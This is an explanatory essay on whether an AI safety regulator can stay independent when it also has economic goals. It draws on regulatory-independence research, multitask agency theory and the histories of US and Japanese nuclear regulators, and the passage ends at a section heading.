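# Can an AI safety regulator stay independent if it must also serve economic goals?

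## What is an independent regulator, and what counts as an economic mandate?

An independent regulator is a public body that applies the law to an industry without taking orders on individual cases from the politicians in office. Many countries have them for energy, telecoms, finance and medicines, and central banks are similar. Governments are now working out whether frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, needs one too. A government that wants AI companies to build data centres and hire people in the country also wants a body that can stop those companies. Often it makes one body responsible for both attracting and regulating them, or keeps the regulator close to the ministers who are trying to attract them.

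### What a safety regulator does

A safety regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce safety requirements on firms. The role is described in most detail for nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide to organising nuclear regulators lists the core functions as writing regulations, licensing, reviewing and assessing safety, inspecting, and enforcing the rules, along with emergency planning and communication with the public. The operator remains responsible for running the plant safely. The regulator decides what the operator must show, checks the evidence, grants or refuses permission, and later checks whether the plant still matches its documentation.

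An AI regulator of this kind would decide which tests a developer must pass before releasing a model, read the results, and license or block the release. If the developer broke the terms of the license, the regulator would fine it or order it to withdraw the model.

An evaluator does only part of a regulator's job. It tests AI models and gives advice, but it cannot compel anyone to act. The UK's AI Security Institute is the standard example. If it finds something alarming, it can tell the developer, tell ministers or publish, but the developer may still go ahead. Because an evaluator has no power to withhold a licence, political pressure would be aimed at what it tests and publishes.

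### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is legal protection from political control. Actual independence is how far a regulator makes decisions in practice without political or industry control. Political scientists have spent two decades measuring the gap between the two.

The formal kind has a fairly standard list of parts, which Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, set out as a checklist:

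- **Appointment.** A head whom one minister picks alone is less protected than one who emerges from a procedure involving several actors.
- **Term.** Longer terms count as more independent, and so do terms that the government cannot renew, because the head then has no reappointment to play for.
- **Dismissal.** The law may forbid it, or allow it only for reasons unrelated to policy.
- **Budget.** Money can come from the government, from fees on the regulated firms, or from both.
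- **Freedom from instruction.** Ministers lack the power to overturn the regulator's decisions or to issue a ministerial direction, which is a binding instruction to a regulator.

The IAEA acknowledges that a regulator cannot be independent of government in every respect, because it works within the state's laws and budget.

Gilardi and Maggetti report a comparison of 16 European regulators that found a weak positive link between formal independence, which comes from legal protection, and independence in practice. The slope was 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, so the link could easily be due to chance, and 16 cases are too few to settle much. Germany's financial regulator scored as more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's scored as less.

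Hanretty and Koop (2012) found more evidence that legal protection matters in *Shall the law set them free?*, a larger study of 87 agencies in Western Europe. Because independence is hard to observe directly, they estimated it from the careers of 321 agency heads, using how often heads left within six months of a change of government and how quickly they turned over in general. Formal independence predicted actual independence once they controlled for the rule of law and the number of political actors who can block a decision, but the effect was modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in legal protection was associated with roughly a quarter of a standard deviation more independence in practice. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and the UK, was associated with around twice that gain.

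This stand-in can mislead, because a head who keeps the job for a decade by never annoying a minister scores as independent. Hanretty and Koop checked the longest-serving heads for this reason and found no sign of subservience. Even so, turnover can't reveal a regulator that quietly favours what ministers want, though it does reveal cruder cases. Britain's Labour government, for example, declined to reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading, then the competition authority. According to a press report that Hanretty and Koop quote, some observers thought he had lost the post for refusing politically inspired inquiries. A rule against dismissal would not have protected him, because ministers only had to let his term run out.

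The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) drew on a survey of 48 regulators and concluded that undue pressure can arise at many points in an agency's life. This is a good reason to look beyond the dismissal clause when judging a regulator's independence.

### Why a government would give the power away

The main explanation for why politicians give power to regulators they cannot control is credible commitment. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, starts from the fact that elected governments are temporary. They have little reason to pursue policies that pay off after the next election, and they cannot bind their successors, so others have good grounds to doubt their promises.

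A government promises strict safety rules while the danger is in the news. Two years later, a large employer threatens to move abroad, or an election is close. Relaxing the rules would bring visible jobs now, while the accident it risks may never happen, or may happen under somebody else. Companies and voters can see this coming, so they doubt the promise from the start. A regulator that ministers cannot overrule makes the promise easier to believe.

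The argument for independent regulation grew out of governments' temptation to hold down utility prices. Once a utility has invested in assets it cannot move, a government can win votes by keeping prices below cost. Majone cites economic historians who argue that American states created nearly thirty utility commissions between 1907 and 1922 to stop cities from doing this. For utilities, independence protected investors, whereas a safety regulator needs it to protect the public from a government that has become too accommodating to investors. Majone's closest example is pollution, where national regulators who set their own level of enforcement are tempted to be lenient with domestic firms.

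Gilardi and Maggetti found that European statutes gave regulators of energy, telecoms and finance consistently more formal independence than regulators of food safety and the environment. They connect this with governments' need to reassure private investors. An AI safety regulator's work is closer to that of food safety and environmental regulators, so a government that copied the nearest precedent would start with weaker protections for the regulator's independence.

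The main objection to an independent regulator is democratic, since safety decisions contain value judgements and the people making them would be unelected. Even the IAEA, a highly technical body, accepts that science provides an objective basis for such decisions but that somebody must still judge how to balance an activity's benefits against its risks. Science cannot determine how much danger of a serious cyberattack a country should accept in return for better medical software. Majone takes the objection seriously, but he would meet it by making regulators answer for their decisions more fully, not by putting them back under ministers.

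Delegation also fails to solve the commitment problem unless the agent is not prone to the same behaviour as the government and the government has no opportunity to influence the agent's decisions (Gilardi 2007, *Same, But Different*). Ministerial control breaks the second condition. An economic mandate makes the first harder to meet, even without ministerial interference, because a regulator with a legal duty to consider investment takes on some of the temptation that delegation was meant to avoid, to a degree that depends on the duty.

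### Economic mandates from weak to strong

An economic mandate is any formal instruction to a regulator to serve growth, competitiveness, investment or a national industry. These instructions vary widely in how strongly they bind the regulator.

| Form | What it requires of the regulator |
|---|---|
| Strategic steer | Nothing binding: ministers publish a statement of what they want the regulator to give weight to |
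| Have-regard duty | To consider growth when deciding, without having to achieve it |
| Secondary objective | To advance growth only as far as is compatible with the primary objective, safety |
| Equal objective | To advance growth and safety, with neither ranked first |
| Promotional mandate | To develop the industry that it also regulates |

An invented case shows the differences. A developer applies for a licence to release a new model. If it gets the licence this month, it will build a data centre in a region that is short of work, with 3,000 jobs; otherwise it will build abroad. Three of the four required sets of tests are complete and raised no concerns. The fourth, on whether the model could help someone break into the control systems of a power grid, needs ten more weeks. The regulator's main legal duty is to keep the risk of serious harm from AI acceptably low. (Real statutes and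 courts vary, so what follows is the general pattern.)

If a regulator has no economic mandate, the data centre is legally irrelevant, and letting it tip the decision would invite a challenge in court. A safety-only regulator can often still weigh the benefits of the model itself, because what counts as an acceptable risk may well depend on what society gets in return.

A strategic steer does not change that legal test. If ministers write that they want regulators to support investment, the regulator can respond in ways the law already allowed, such as putting more staff on the fourth set of tests and finishing in six weeks, but it cannot lawfully use the steer as a reason to skip them.

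Under a have-regard duty, the regulator must consider the 3,000 jobs and should be able to show that it did. It may then give them very little weight and refuse the licence. The developer could go to court if the regulator had ignored the jobs, but not merely because other considerations outweighed them.

A secondary objective demands more. The regulator must now look for a way to keep the investment without reducing safety, perhaps by allowing release to a small group of vetted users while testing continues, with full release to follow. If two options are equally safe, it should take the one that is better for growth. It may not accept extra danger in exchange for the data centre. That ranking is firm where someone can measure the risk. In this case, nobody knows yet whether an early release is compatible with safety, because the tests that would show this have not been completed. An official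 who wants to say yes therefore has some room to call the early release compatible, and the wording of the statute may not clearly show that the official is wrong.

If the economic objective ranks equally with safety, the regulator may lawfully trade one against the other. It may decide that 3,000 jobs justify a small and uncertain risk to the grid, or that they don't. Unless the legislature has said how to weigh the two, the regulator must decide for itself. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organise such agencies, uses the term "priority goal ambiguity" for this freedom to decide which of several goals comes first. This freedom strengthens the democratic objection, because unelected officials make a larger value judgement than they would without it.

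A promotional mandate changes the regulator's relationship with the applicant, as well as how it weighs safety against economic goals. A regulator can sometimes serve general economic growth by refusing a firm, if a disaster would cost the economy more than the firm brings in. Developing the AI industry is a narrower goal, and each refusal counts against it. The regulator may even have helped to attract the data centre, in which case it would be judging the safety of its own project. A clause putting safety first would help, but the regulator would still have a stake in the decision.

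Many public-interest goals that governments add to a regulator's mandate do not favour the industry, but they can still blur the regulator's priorities. A duty to protect competition might count against the licence if the new model would entrench a company that already dominates the market. Fairness might require further tests of whether the model works as well for speakers of minority languages. Effects on jobs could count for or against the licence, since the same model that brings construction work to one region may replace office workers in another. These goals take up staff and time, and they give officials more to rank. Carrigan and Poole note that agencies running several regulatory programmes meet much the same difficulties as agencies that combine regulation with other work.

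### Purpose, instruction and money

A regulator's purpose, who can instruct it and who funds it are separate matters, and knowing one reveals little about the others. Hanretty and Koop score formal independence on 22 items, from the length of the head's term to control over staffing, but none records the agency's purpose. A regulator could therefore score near the top of their scale even if its statute opened with a mandate to promote the industry, and it would then serve the industry without instruction from a minister. A regulator could also have safety as its only purpose but answer to a minister who can overrule it whenever its decisions threaten a factory.

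An agency's source of funding is also a poor guide to the rest of its legal protection. Hanretty and Koop estimated how well each item separates strongly protected agencies from weakly protected ones. Whether the agency's head may hold another public office does this well (1.52 on their measure), but the source of funding barely does it (0.13).

A regulator's source of funding can matter a good deal in practice. Carrigan and Poole report that many scholars consider self-funding the most important safeguard of independence, because politicians who cannot remove an agency's head can still cut its budget. The usual alternative to public money is fees from the regulated firms, which raises the fear of regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Carrigan and Poole found little systematic evidence that fees have this effect.

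The IAEA's guide allows a nuclear regulator to charge for its work but warns against relying on income from fines. It also recommends that no part of government responsible for developing or promoting nuclear technology should decide or approve the regulator's budget. Applied to AI, the same rule would prevent any ministry responsible for attracting AI investment from having that control over the AI regulator's budget.

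## Why would a second goal draw effort away from safety?

An economic mandate can weaken a regulator's safety work even if no minister interferes and no official wants to please the industry. A regulator has only so many engineers and so many hours, and its staff notice which results their superiors care about.

Multitask agency theory is the economics of how an agent divides effort among tasks when some are easier to measure or reward than others. The agent is whoever does the work, here the regulator's officials, and the principal is whoever wants it done, here the public or a government acting for it. The theory's best-known prediction, called effort substitution, is that rewarding a task that is easy to measure, such as getting new data centres built, draws effort away from one that is hard to measure, such as preventing disasters.

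### Two tasks and one pool of effort

The standard model comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which begins with schoolteachers. A school can test basic skills but can hardly test curiosity. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, they have a reason to neglect whatever the tests leave out. Critics of such schemes argue that a flat salary would do less harm, and the model shows when they are right.

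An agent chooses how much effort to put into each of two tasks. Effort is a burden to the agent, and work on one task can make work on the other harder or easier. The principal benefits from both tasks but can measure only task 1, with some error. The principal pays a fixed wage plus a reward of α₁ per unit of measured result. The agent dislikes risk, so pay that depends partly on luck has to be higher on average.

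The agent works on each task until a little more effort would cost more than it brings in. The principal knows this and chooses the reward that leaves the two of them best off in total:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

- **B₁ and B₂** are the values to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task and on the unmeasured one.
- **C₁₂** is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. It is positive if the tasks compete and negative if they help each other.
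- **C₁₁ and C₂₂** are how quickly each task gets more costly as the agent does more of it.
- **r** is the agent's dislike of risk, and **σ₁²** is the error in measuring task 1.

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort the agent drops for each extra unit of measured effort. The numerator is therefore the value of more measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. The denominator shrinks the reward when the measure is noisy or the agent dislikes risk. If the numerator is zero, the best reward is also zero, even if the principal can measure task 1 perfectly.

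The formula assumes that the agent does some of the unmeasured task without reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom defend this by supposing that people enjoy work up to a point, which seems reasonable for officials who chose a career in safety.

Suppose growth is the measured task and safety the unmeasured one. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes in growth effort and safety effort from what officials would supply without a reward, and let the personal cost of those changes be ½d₁² + ½d₂² + γ·d₁·d₂, so that C₁₂ is γ and C₁₁ and C₂₂ both equal 1. Society values a unit of growth effort at 1 and a unit of safety effort at 2. Suppose someone offers officials a reward of 0.3 per unit of growth effort and nothing for safety.

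Officials raise growth effort until its marginal cost, d₁ + γ·d₂, reaches 0.3. They adjust safety effort until its marginal cost, d₂ + γ·d₁, is back at zero. Solving the two equations gives these results:

| | Tasks compete (γ = 0.5) | Tasks help each other (γ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in growth effort | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Change in safety effort | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Gross gain to society | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
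| Cost of the effort | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Net result | −0.06 | +0.74 |
| Best reward if growth is perfectly measurable | 0 | 2 |

If the tasks compete, society gains nothing from the extra growth work and loses 0.06 because of the effort it took. If the tasks complement each other, the same reward also improves safety, and the best reward is twice the value of growth effort alone. Growth effort rises by 0.4 in both cases, so a minister who looked only at growth would think the reward worked equally well in both.

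Rewarding growth can benefit society even when it reduces safety effort. With γ at 0.25, safety effort drops by 0.08, but society is still about 0.11 better off. Some reward is worthwhile as long as γ stays below B₁/B₂, which is 0.5 here. If society valued safety effort at ten times growth effort, the limit would be 0.1. Much of the disagreement over economic mandates for an AI regulator is about how far the tasks compete and how much a little more safety work is worth, and nobody has measured either. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe will value extra safety work very highly and want almost no reward for growth.

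The effect is stronger if both tasks draw on the same hours and an hour is equally tiring on either one. Any reward for the measured task then leads the worker to move all their effort to it from the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners seldom pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and annoying. A homeowner can see when the job is finished but can't easily check how carefully it was done, and a careless job is worthless. The best contract in that case is a flat fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

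### What takes the place of pay

Pay in government depends little on results, so a regulator's staff do not earn more for each data centre. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, gives several reasons for this. Agencies have many goals, some of which are hard to measure, and nobody has agreed how much each should count. There is often no similar agency to compare with. Officials work hard largely for the sake of their careers, because good work can bring promotion, reappointment or a job elsewhere.

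Career rewards can distort effort much as bonuses do. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) points out that some signs of good performance are more visible than others, so people who want to impress their superiors concentrate on the visible ones. He also thinks that performance indicators can have a surprisingly strong effect even with little or no money attached, because staff learn from them what management wants.

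In a regulator, the 0.3 in the worked example could stand for a larger budget after a good year for investment, a second term for the head, a minister's praise, or a published table of jobs created and licences issued on time. None of these has to be in the statute, so the legal strength of an economic mandate is an unreliable guide to how much effort it will draw. A duty to have regard to growth may change very little if nobody checks how the regulator carries it out, while a non-binding strategic steer could matter a great deal if it comes from the minister who decides whether to reappoint the head.

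Tirole (2023), in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, warns that if bodies such as central banks and competition authorities take on social goals without new resources, they may have to take staff from their core work, a problem he calls "mission substitution". He expects this especially when the new mission is a priority for politicians who can influence the careers of the agency's leaders. Extra money would help an AI safety regulator, since it could hire new staff for the growth work, but its head would still have to divide their time between growth and safety.

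### Why nobody gets credit for the accident that didn't happen

Holmström observes that the best incentive scheme rewards an agent according to how much more likely the result is if the agent worked hard than if the agent didn't. A result that is about equally likely either way, such as a year without a disaster, should therefore carry almost no reward or penalty.

As an invented example, suppose a careful head of the regulator keeps the yearly chance of a serious AI accident at 1%, while a careless one lets it rise to 2%. Over a five-year term, the careful head has a 95% chance of avoiding a serious accident, and the careless head has a 90% chance. After five years without one, an observer who started at even odds would be about 51% confident that the head was careful. Reaching 90% confidence would take more than two centuries without a serious accident.

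An observer learns more from an accident, but even then the odds of carelessness only rise to two to one. The accident may also happen after the responsible head has left, whereas a head who approves a data centre can still be in office when it opens. Growth results are noisy too, because the company might have built there anyway. By the formula, this noise should reduce the reward for growth, but a minister can announce 3,000 jobs without proving that the regulator caused them.

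The obvious way to measure a regulator's safety work is to count the inspections it completes, the models it tests and the faults it finds. This helps if the counts track safety, but it can backfire if they don't. For example, a target for the number of models tested rewards short tests. Holmström recounts that after American schools came under pressure to raise test scores, investigators in Atlanta found cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they examined, with teachers and principals correcting pupils' answers.

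Holmström also gives an industrial example, the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, and he thinks this probably contributed to the spill. Successful exploration was easy to see, while a slightly late repair to a backup system would have seemed to add almost no risk. His example concerns pressure inside a company, but a regulator's staff make similar choices when they decide whether to run one more test, and the added risk from skipping it is just as hard to see.

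### Careers, missions and autonomy

A second goal can draw effort away from safety, and it can also reduce the agency's total effort. In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) studied officials who are motivated by their reputations and concluded that pursuing several missions weakens their incentives. The problem is worse if the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are unsure which ones the agency is pursuing.

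The reasoning starts from an earlier model by Holmström, which Tirole's 1993 paper sets out. In this model, nobody, including the official, knows how able the official is. Outsiders judge ability from results and offer better jobs to people who seem able, so the official works hard to seem able. Outsiders expect this effort and allow for it, but the official still can't ease off, because outsiders would mistake the poor results for low ability. The incentive to work hard weakens when results have less effect on the official's reputation.

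Tirole considers an official whose result in each task is ability multiplied by effort, plus luck. Suppose ability has an average and variance of 1, luck in each task has a variance of 1, and total effort is 1. If outsiders know that all the effort goes into safety, their best estimate of the official's ability is halfway between the average and the result they see. A small increase in effort then improves the official's reputation by half the size of that increase. If the official divides the effort equally between safety and growth, ability contributes half as much to each result, while luck varies just as much. The same increase in effort now improves the official's reputation by only a third of its size. The gain in reputation from extra effort is therefore a third smaller, even though outsiders see two results instead of one.

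An even division is also unstable in this model. If the official slightly prefers one task, all the effort moves to it and outsiders learn to watch it, which reinforces the preference. Tirole suggests that a small formal incentive may be enough to determine which mission the official pursues. He also finds cases where a balance can last, such as when only an able official could succeed at both tasks, so success at one is weak evidence of ability. For a regulator, this would mean that the people who matter to the head's career are impressed by safety and growth together but not by either alone.

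When a regulator's mission is fuzzy, half its officials might pursue safety and half growth, and outsiders can't tell which goal each official is pursuing. In the examples that Tirole and Dewatripont had worked out by 1993, outsiders then gave officials less credit for success and less blame for failure, and officials worked less hard than they would with one known mission. Giving safety and growth equal weight comes close to creating a fuzzy mission. The regulator's head can excuse a missed inspection by pointing to the investment it helped to secure, and a slow licence by pointing to safety. Making growth a secondary objective should do less damage because safety at least comes first under the statute.

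Dewatripont and colleagues also conclude that agencies with several missions get less autonomy as a result, which links a regulator's mandate to its independence. If results no longer show whether an agency is doing well, the people above it have more reason to supervise its decisions directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly conclude that the harder it is to measure and reward an employee's main task, the more an employer gains by restricting what else the employee may do. They see much bureaucratic red tape as a sensible response to this problem.

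Tirole adds a political reason in *Socially Responsible Agencies*. Independent agencies can claim freedom from political interference because their powers are limited and someone else chose their mission. If they take on political questions, they risk losing that independence. He thinks the European Central Bank might have lost its independence in 2015 if Greece had left the euro and Greek citizens had suffered as a result. An AI regulator that weighed jobs against the risk of a cyberattack would also put its independence at risk.

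An economic mandate could therefore reduce independence without any change to the rules on appointment or dismissal. More supervision by ministers would give them more chances to reward growth. This prediction is based on governments' incentives, and some governments may leave a confused agency alone.

### Separate bodies for opposed causes

If one body does badly with two conflicting goals, a government could give each goal to a different body. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue for this in *Advocates*. As Tirole later summarized it, separate agencies that each argue for one cause may serve the government better than a single agency with several missions, even though the single agency can settle conflicts more easily.

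A second goal can weaken an official's incentive to look for evidence of danger. Suppose one official must look for evidence both for and against releasing an AI model, and the official's reputation depends only on the final decision. If the official finds strong evidence of danger and equally strong evidence of benefit, the two cancel and the government leaves things as they are, just as it would have if the official had found nothing. The official then gets no credit for the hard work of searching on both sides. Two officials with one side each don't have this problem, because each gains by finding evidence that moves the decision.

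*Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the same line of research, extends the analysis to contracts that reward the information itself as well as the decision, and finds that partisan experts are still cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

When agencies argue for opposing goals, someone else has to decide between them. In Tirole's example, a prime minister decides between the economics ministry and a spending ministry. This arrangement suits broad policy, such as how strict the national rules on AI should be, better than it suits individual licences. If the safety regulator only argues its case and the prime minister decides on each licence, the decision returns to the politicians whose promises on safety were hard to believe. A safety regulator with a single goal and the final say on licences would avoid that, but it would be a judge as well as an advocate, and it might give too little weight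 to what the country loses when it refuses a licence.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also reach separation, but by different reasoning. In their model of two identical workers and many tasks, the best arrangement gives the hard-to-measure tasks to one worker and the easy ones to the other, who then gets stronger rewards. They warn that the model exaggerates how freely an employer can split up work. A factory can't assign speed to one worker and care to another if both go into making the same part. The same may be true of a licensing decision, since duration and thoroughness are properties of the same test.

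### Pride, several masters and tasks that help each other

Many safety officials would do careful work whatever their minister rewarded. The model allows for this, because professional pride sets the level of safety effort that officials supply unprompted. In the worked example, safety effort then falls by 0.2 from that level. Pride raises the starting level, but officials still shift effort away from safety unless they refuse to trade safety work for anything else.

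Pride can also determine which task suffers. Dewatripont and colleagues found that professionalisation gives an agency a sense of mission. Tirole's 1993 paper gives an example from the US Federal Trade Commission, where a case gets a more legal or more economic treatment depending on which profession handles it. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, whom Tirole quotes, observed that agencies with a strong mission pay little attention to anything outside it, as when diplomats take little interest in embassy security. A regulator full of safety engineers might likewise do the minimum on growth, while an investment agency that acquired safety duties would be more likely to neglect safety. Much therefore depends on which job the staff think they joined to do, and a new AI regulator would have few habits to fall back on.

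Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also assumes a single boss who cares about both tasks. In the competing case, that boss would see the harm and set the reward for growth at zero. A regulator answers to ministers, legislators, courts and the public, whose wishes differ and change. If growth is perfectly measurable and a minister who cares only about growth sets the reward, the minister's best choice under the formula is 1, and safety effort drops by 0.67, more than three times as far as before. A legislature that asks hard questions about safety could counteract this. The theory is more worrying for a regulator if the only overseer watching it closely is the one who wants investment.

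The most serious objection to the whole argument is that when tasks help each other, a second goal increases effort on safety instead of reducing it. Clear testing standards or better testing software, for example, might make both safety reviews and licensing easier. Growth work of this sort could leave officials with more time for safety, and rewarding it would be sensible.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's result depends on whether doing one task makes the other less work for officials. Politicians who say that safety and growth go together usually mean that people will buy AI products only if they trust them. This may well be true, but it concerns the benefits of safety rather than the officials' workload. Public trust could make safety enormously valuable to the economy while the same ten evaluators still had to choose between finishing a test and helping an investor with an application. A growth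 mandate could include both work that makes safety tasks easier and work that competes with them for time, so its effect would depend on which kind its targets reward.

The theory also deals with effort, while much of a regulator's work is judgement. An official can read an ambiguous test result generously without working any less hard. If growth brings approval, even an official with plenty of time may be tempted to do this, and extra staff would not remove the temptation. Holmstrom and Milgrom's own evidence also comes from business. Electronics firms tend to employ their sales staff directly when individual sales are hard to measure, and fast-food chains give franchisees most of the takings but pay the managers of company-owned restaurants a flat salary. Finding out whether public agencies behave the same way requires looking at the record of real regulators.

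## What happened when nuclear regulators also answered for the nuclear industry?

Nuclear power has the longest record of regulators with a stake in the industry they regulate. In 1954 the US Congress made one agency responsible for both developing and regulating nuclear power, then split the agency up twenty years later. Japan kept its regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Since 2024 the United States has moved back towards giving its nuclear regulator an economic mandate.

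### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) already ran America's nuclear weapons programme when the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave it two more jobs. It had to promote nuclear energy by encouraging "widespread participation" in its development and peaceful use, and it had to protect the public from radiation. Members of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC feared that Britain and the Soviet Union were pulling ahead, and they kept pressing the agency for more reactors.

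J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock recount these events in a 2010 history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inherited the AEC's safety work. The NRC has an interest in showing that the AEC needed replacing, but they quote AEC officials at length and give the AEC's staff a good deal of credit.

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a complex and little-tested type that makes new fuel as it runs, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded that nobody yet had enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he would attend the ground-breaking on 8 August. The commissioners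 granted the permit on 2 August by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily grant a permit before settling the safety questions, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan.

The decision is more defensible than it sounds, because the permit covered only construction. The company would need another licence before it could load fuel, and it was supposed to have resolved the experts' doubts by then. But keeping a finished reactor idle costs far more than refusing permission to build one, so the AEC had made it harder to refuse the second licence. The reactor did run, and in 1966 part of its fuel melted after loose metal blocked the flow of coolant, though nobody was hurt.

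Walker and Wellock think Atomic Energy Commission officials saw development as more urgent than safety, but not more important. Anyone could see whether a company had built a reactor, whereas safety was largely a matter of judgement. Officials also found it easier to assume that somebody would solve the safety problems than that somebody would build the plants. This goes a little beyond effort substitution, because the wish for visible progress also affected how officials read the evidence.

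The AEC's research budget is a plainer case. By the late 1960s utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although operators had experience only with units of about 200 megawatts or less. In 1967 an AEC task force warned that if a large reactor lost its cooling water and the emergency cooling also failed, the molten core might break through the containment building, the last barrier between the fuel and the public. Safety therefore depended on emergency cooling systems, and there was hardly any experimental evidence that they would work. The AEC had planned a test reactor in Idaho to provide that evidence, but it moved money from that project and other safety research to the breeder reactor, which AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg called "a priority national goal". The outside experts and the AEC's own regulatory staff complained. The test reactor fell badly behind schedule, though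 weak management and a design change also slowed it.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests of emergency cooling. Their electrically heated core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break in the system without reaching the core. The model was too crude to prove that a real system would fail, but the results cast doubt on the methods the AEC used to predict that one would work. At the time, utilities wanted faster licences and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to back the breeder reactor. The AEC withheld the results even from its oversight committee in Congress and published interim cooling standards before its own task force had finished. The hearings that followed took up 135 days.

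The AEC could also be strict. It imposed requirements that the industry fought, and in 1971 it proposed design targets that would cut permitted radioactive releases by a factor of about 100. Its mandate to promote nuclear power did not make it quick to issue permits either. One utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while their caseload grew by about 600%, and the average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year to over 18 months.

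Congressional staff considered splitting the AEC in the 1950s but advised against it, mainly because they expected a purely regulatory body to have trouble recruiting qualified people. By 1974, both the AEC's critics and President Nixon supported a split. The critics said the AEC was a fox guarding the henhouse, while Nixon, facing an oil embargo, wanted an agency that would concentrate on licensing plants and presumably do it faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC opened the following January alongside a separate development agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

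The NRC (2014) said the split made oversight of the industry credible. But the split did not prevent accidents. In 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor it oversaw at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down.

### Japan's regulator and the ministry around it

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was responsible only for safety, but it belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. Officials rotated between the agency and the rest of the ministry.

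On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which the utility TEPCO owned. Three reactors melted down and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, NAIIC, which reported in July 2012. NAIIC had legal power to demand documents, and had to use it on NISA after NISA failed to respond to several requests.

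According to NAIIC, NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all the plant's electricity, and that a wave bigger than the accepted estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the core. The estimate came from a Japan Society of Civil Engineers method that power companies had improperly helped decide on. NISA adopted the method without checking whether it was valid. NISA also knew that TEPCO was putting off better defences, but gave it no specific instructions to build them.

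NISA also told operators that they need not plan for a station blackout, in which a plant loses all its normal and emergency power, because a blackout was unlikely and other measures were in place. It then asked the operators to write the report explaining why. This is the most damaging of NAIIC's findings because it shows that the regulator reached its conclusion first and then asked the industry to justify it.

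Something similar happened with earthquake safety. After Japan tightened its guidelines in 2006, operators had until June 2009 to check their plants against them. TEPCO decided internally to move its deadline to January 2016. NISA knew the plant needed both the checks and reinforcement, but TEPCO had not reinforced any of the three oldest reactors when the earthquake came.

NAIIC recommended a strict "no-return rule", under which officials who join the regulator can't go back to a ministry that promotes nuclear power, such as METI. This fits the theory of career concerns, since an official who expects to return to METI in two years has a reason to avoid annoying it now, even if nobody there ever mentions nuclear safety.

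How much NISA's place in METI contributed to the disaster is less clear. NAIIC says it made things worse, as did NISA's lack of expertise and its long-standing public position that the plants were safe. Operators also resisted new rules because they feared lawsuits and interruptions to their plants. NISA could have made any of the decisions above without an order from a minister. NAIIC says the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body outside METI, also went along with TEPCO, so moving NISA to another ministry might not have been enough.

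The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA in September 2012. It is a commission under the Environment Ministry, with a no-return rule for its staff. Operators had previously designed their own precautions against severe accidents. In 2013 the NRA made such precautions compulsory and applied the new standards to existing plants. It has also disagreed with NAIIC about the accident itself. NAIIC suspected that the earthquake might have cracked a pipe and that a small leak could have lost tens of tons of coolant over ten hours. The NRA calculated a loss of at most 2.3 tons, too little to damage the core while other safety systems worked. This weakens NAIIC's account of the physics but not its documentary evidence about how NISA dealt with operators. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, from a separate government inquiry, also found that NISA and TEPCO had prepared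 too little for a tsunami or a severe accident.

Japan had joined a treaty meant to prevent this sort of arrangement. Governments drew up the Convention on Nuclear Safety between 1992 and 1994, after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, according to the IAEA (2024). Article 8 requires each country to give its regulator adequate authority, staff and money, and to take "appropriate steps to ensure an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The article leaves open whether two bodies in the same ministry can be effectively separate. It is also weakly enforced, since countries report on their own compliance and review one another's reports. The wording did not force Japan to move NISA, and Japan did so only after the disaster.

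### Learning from disasters

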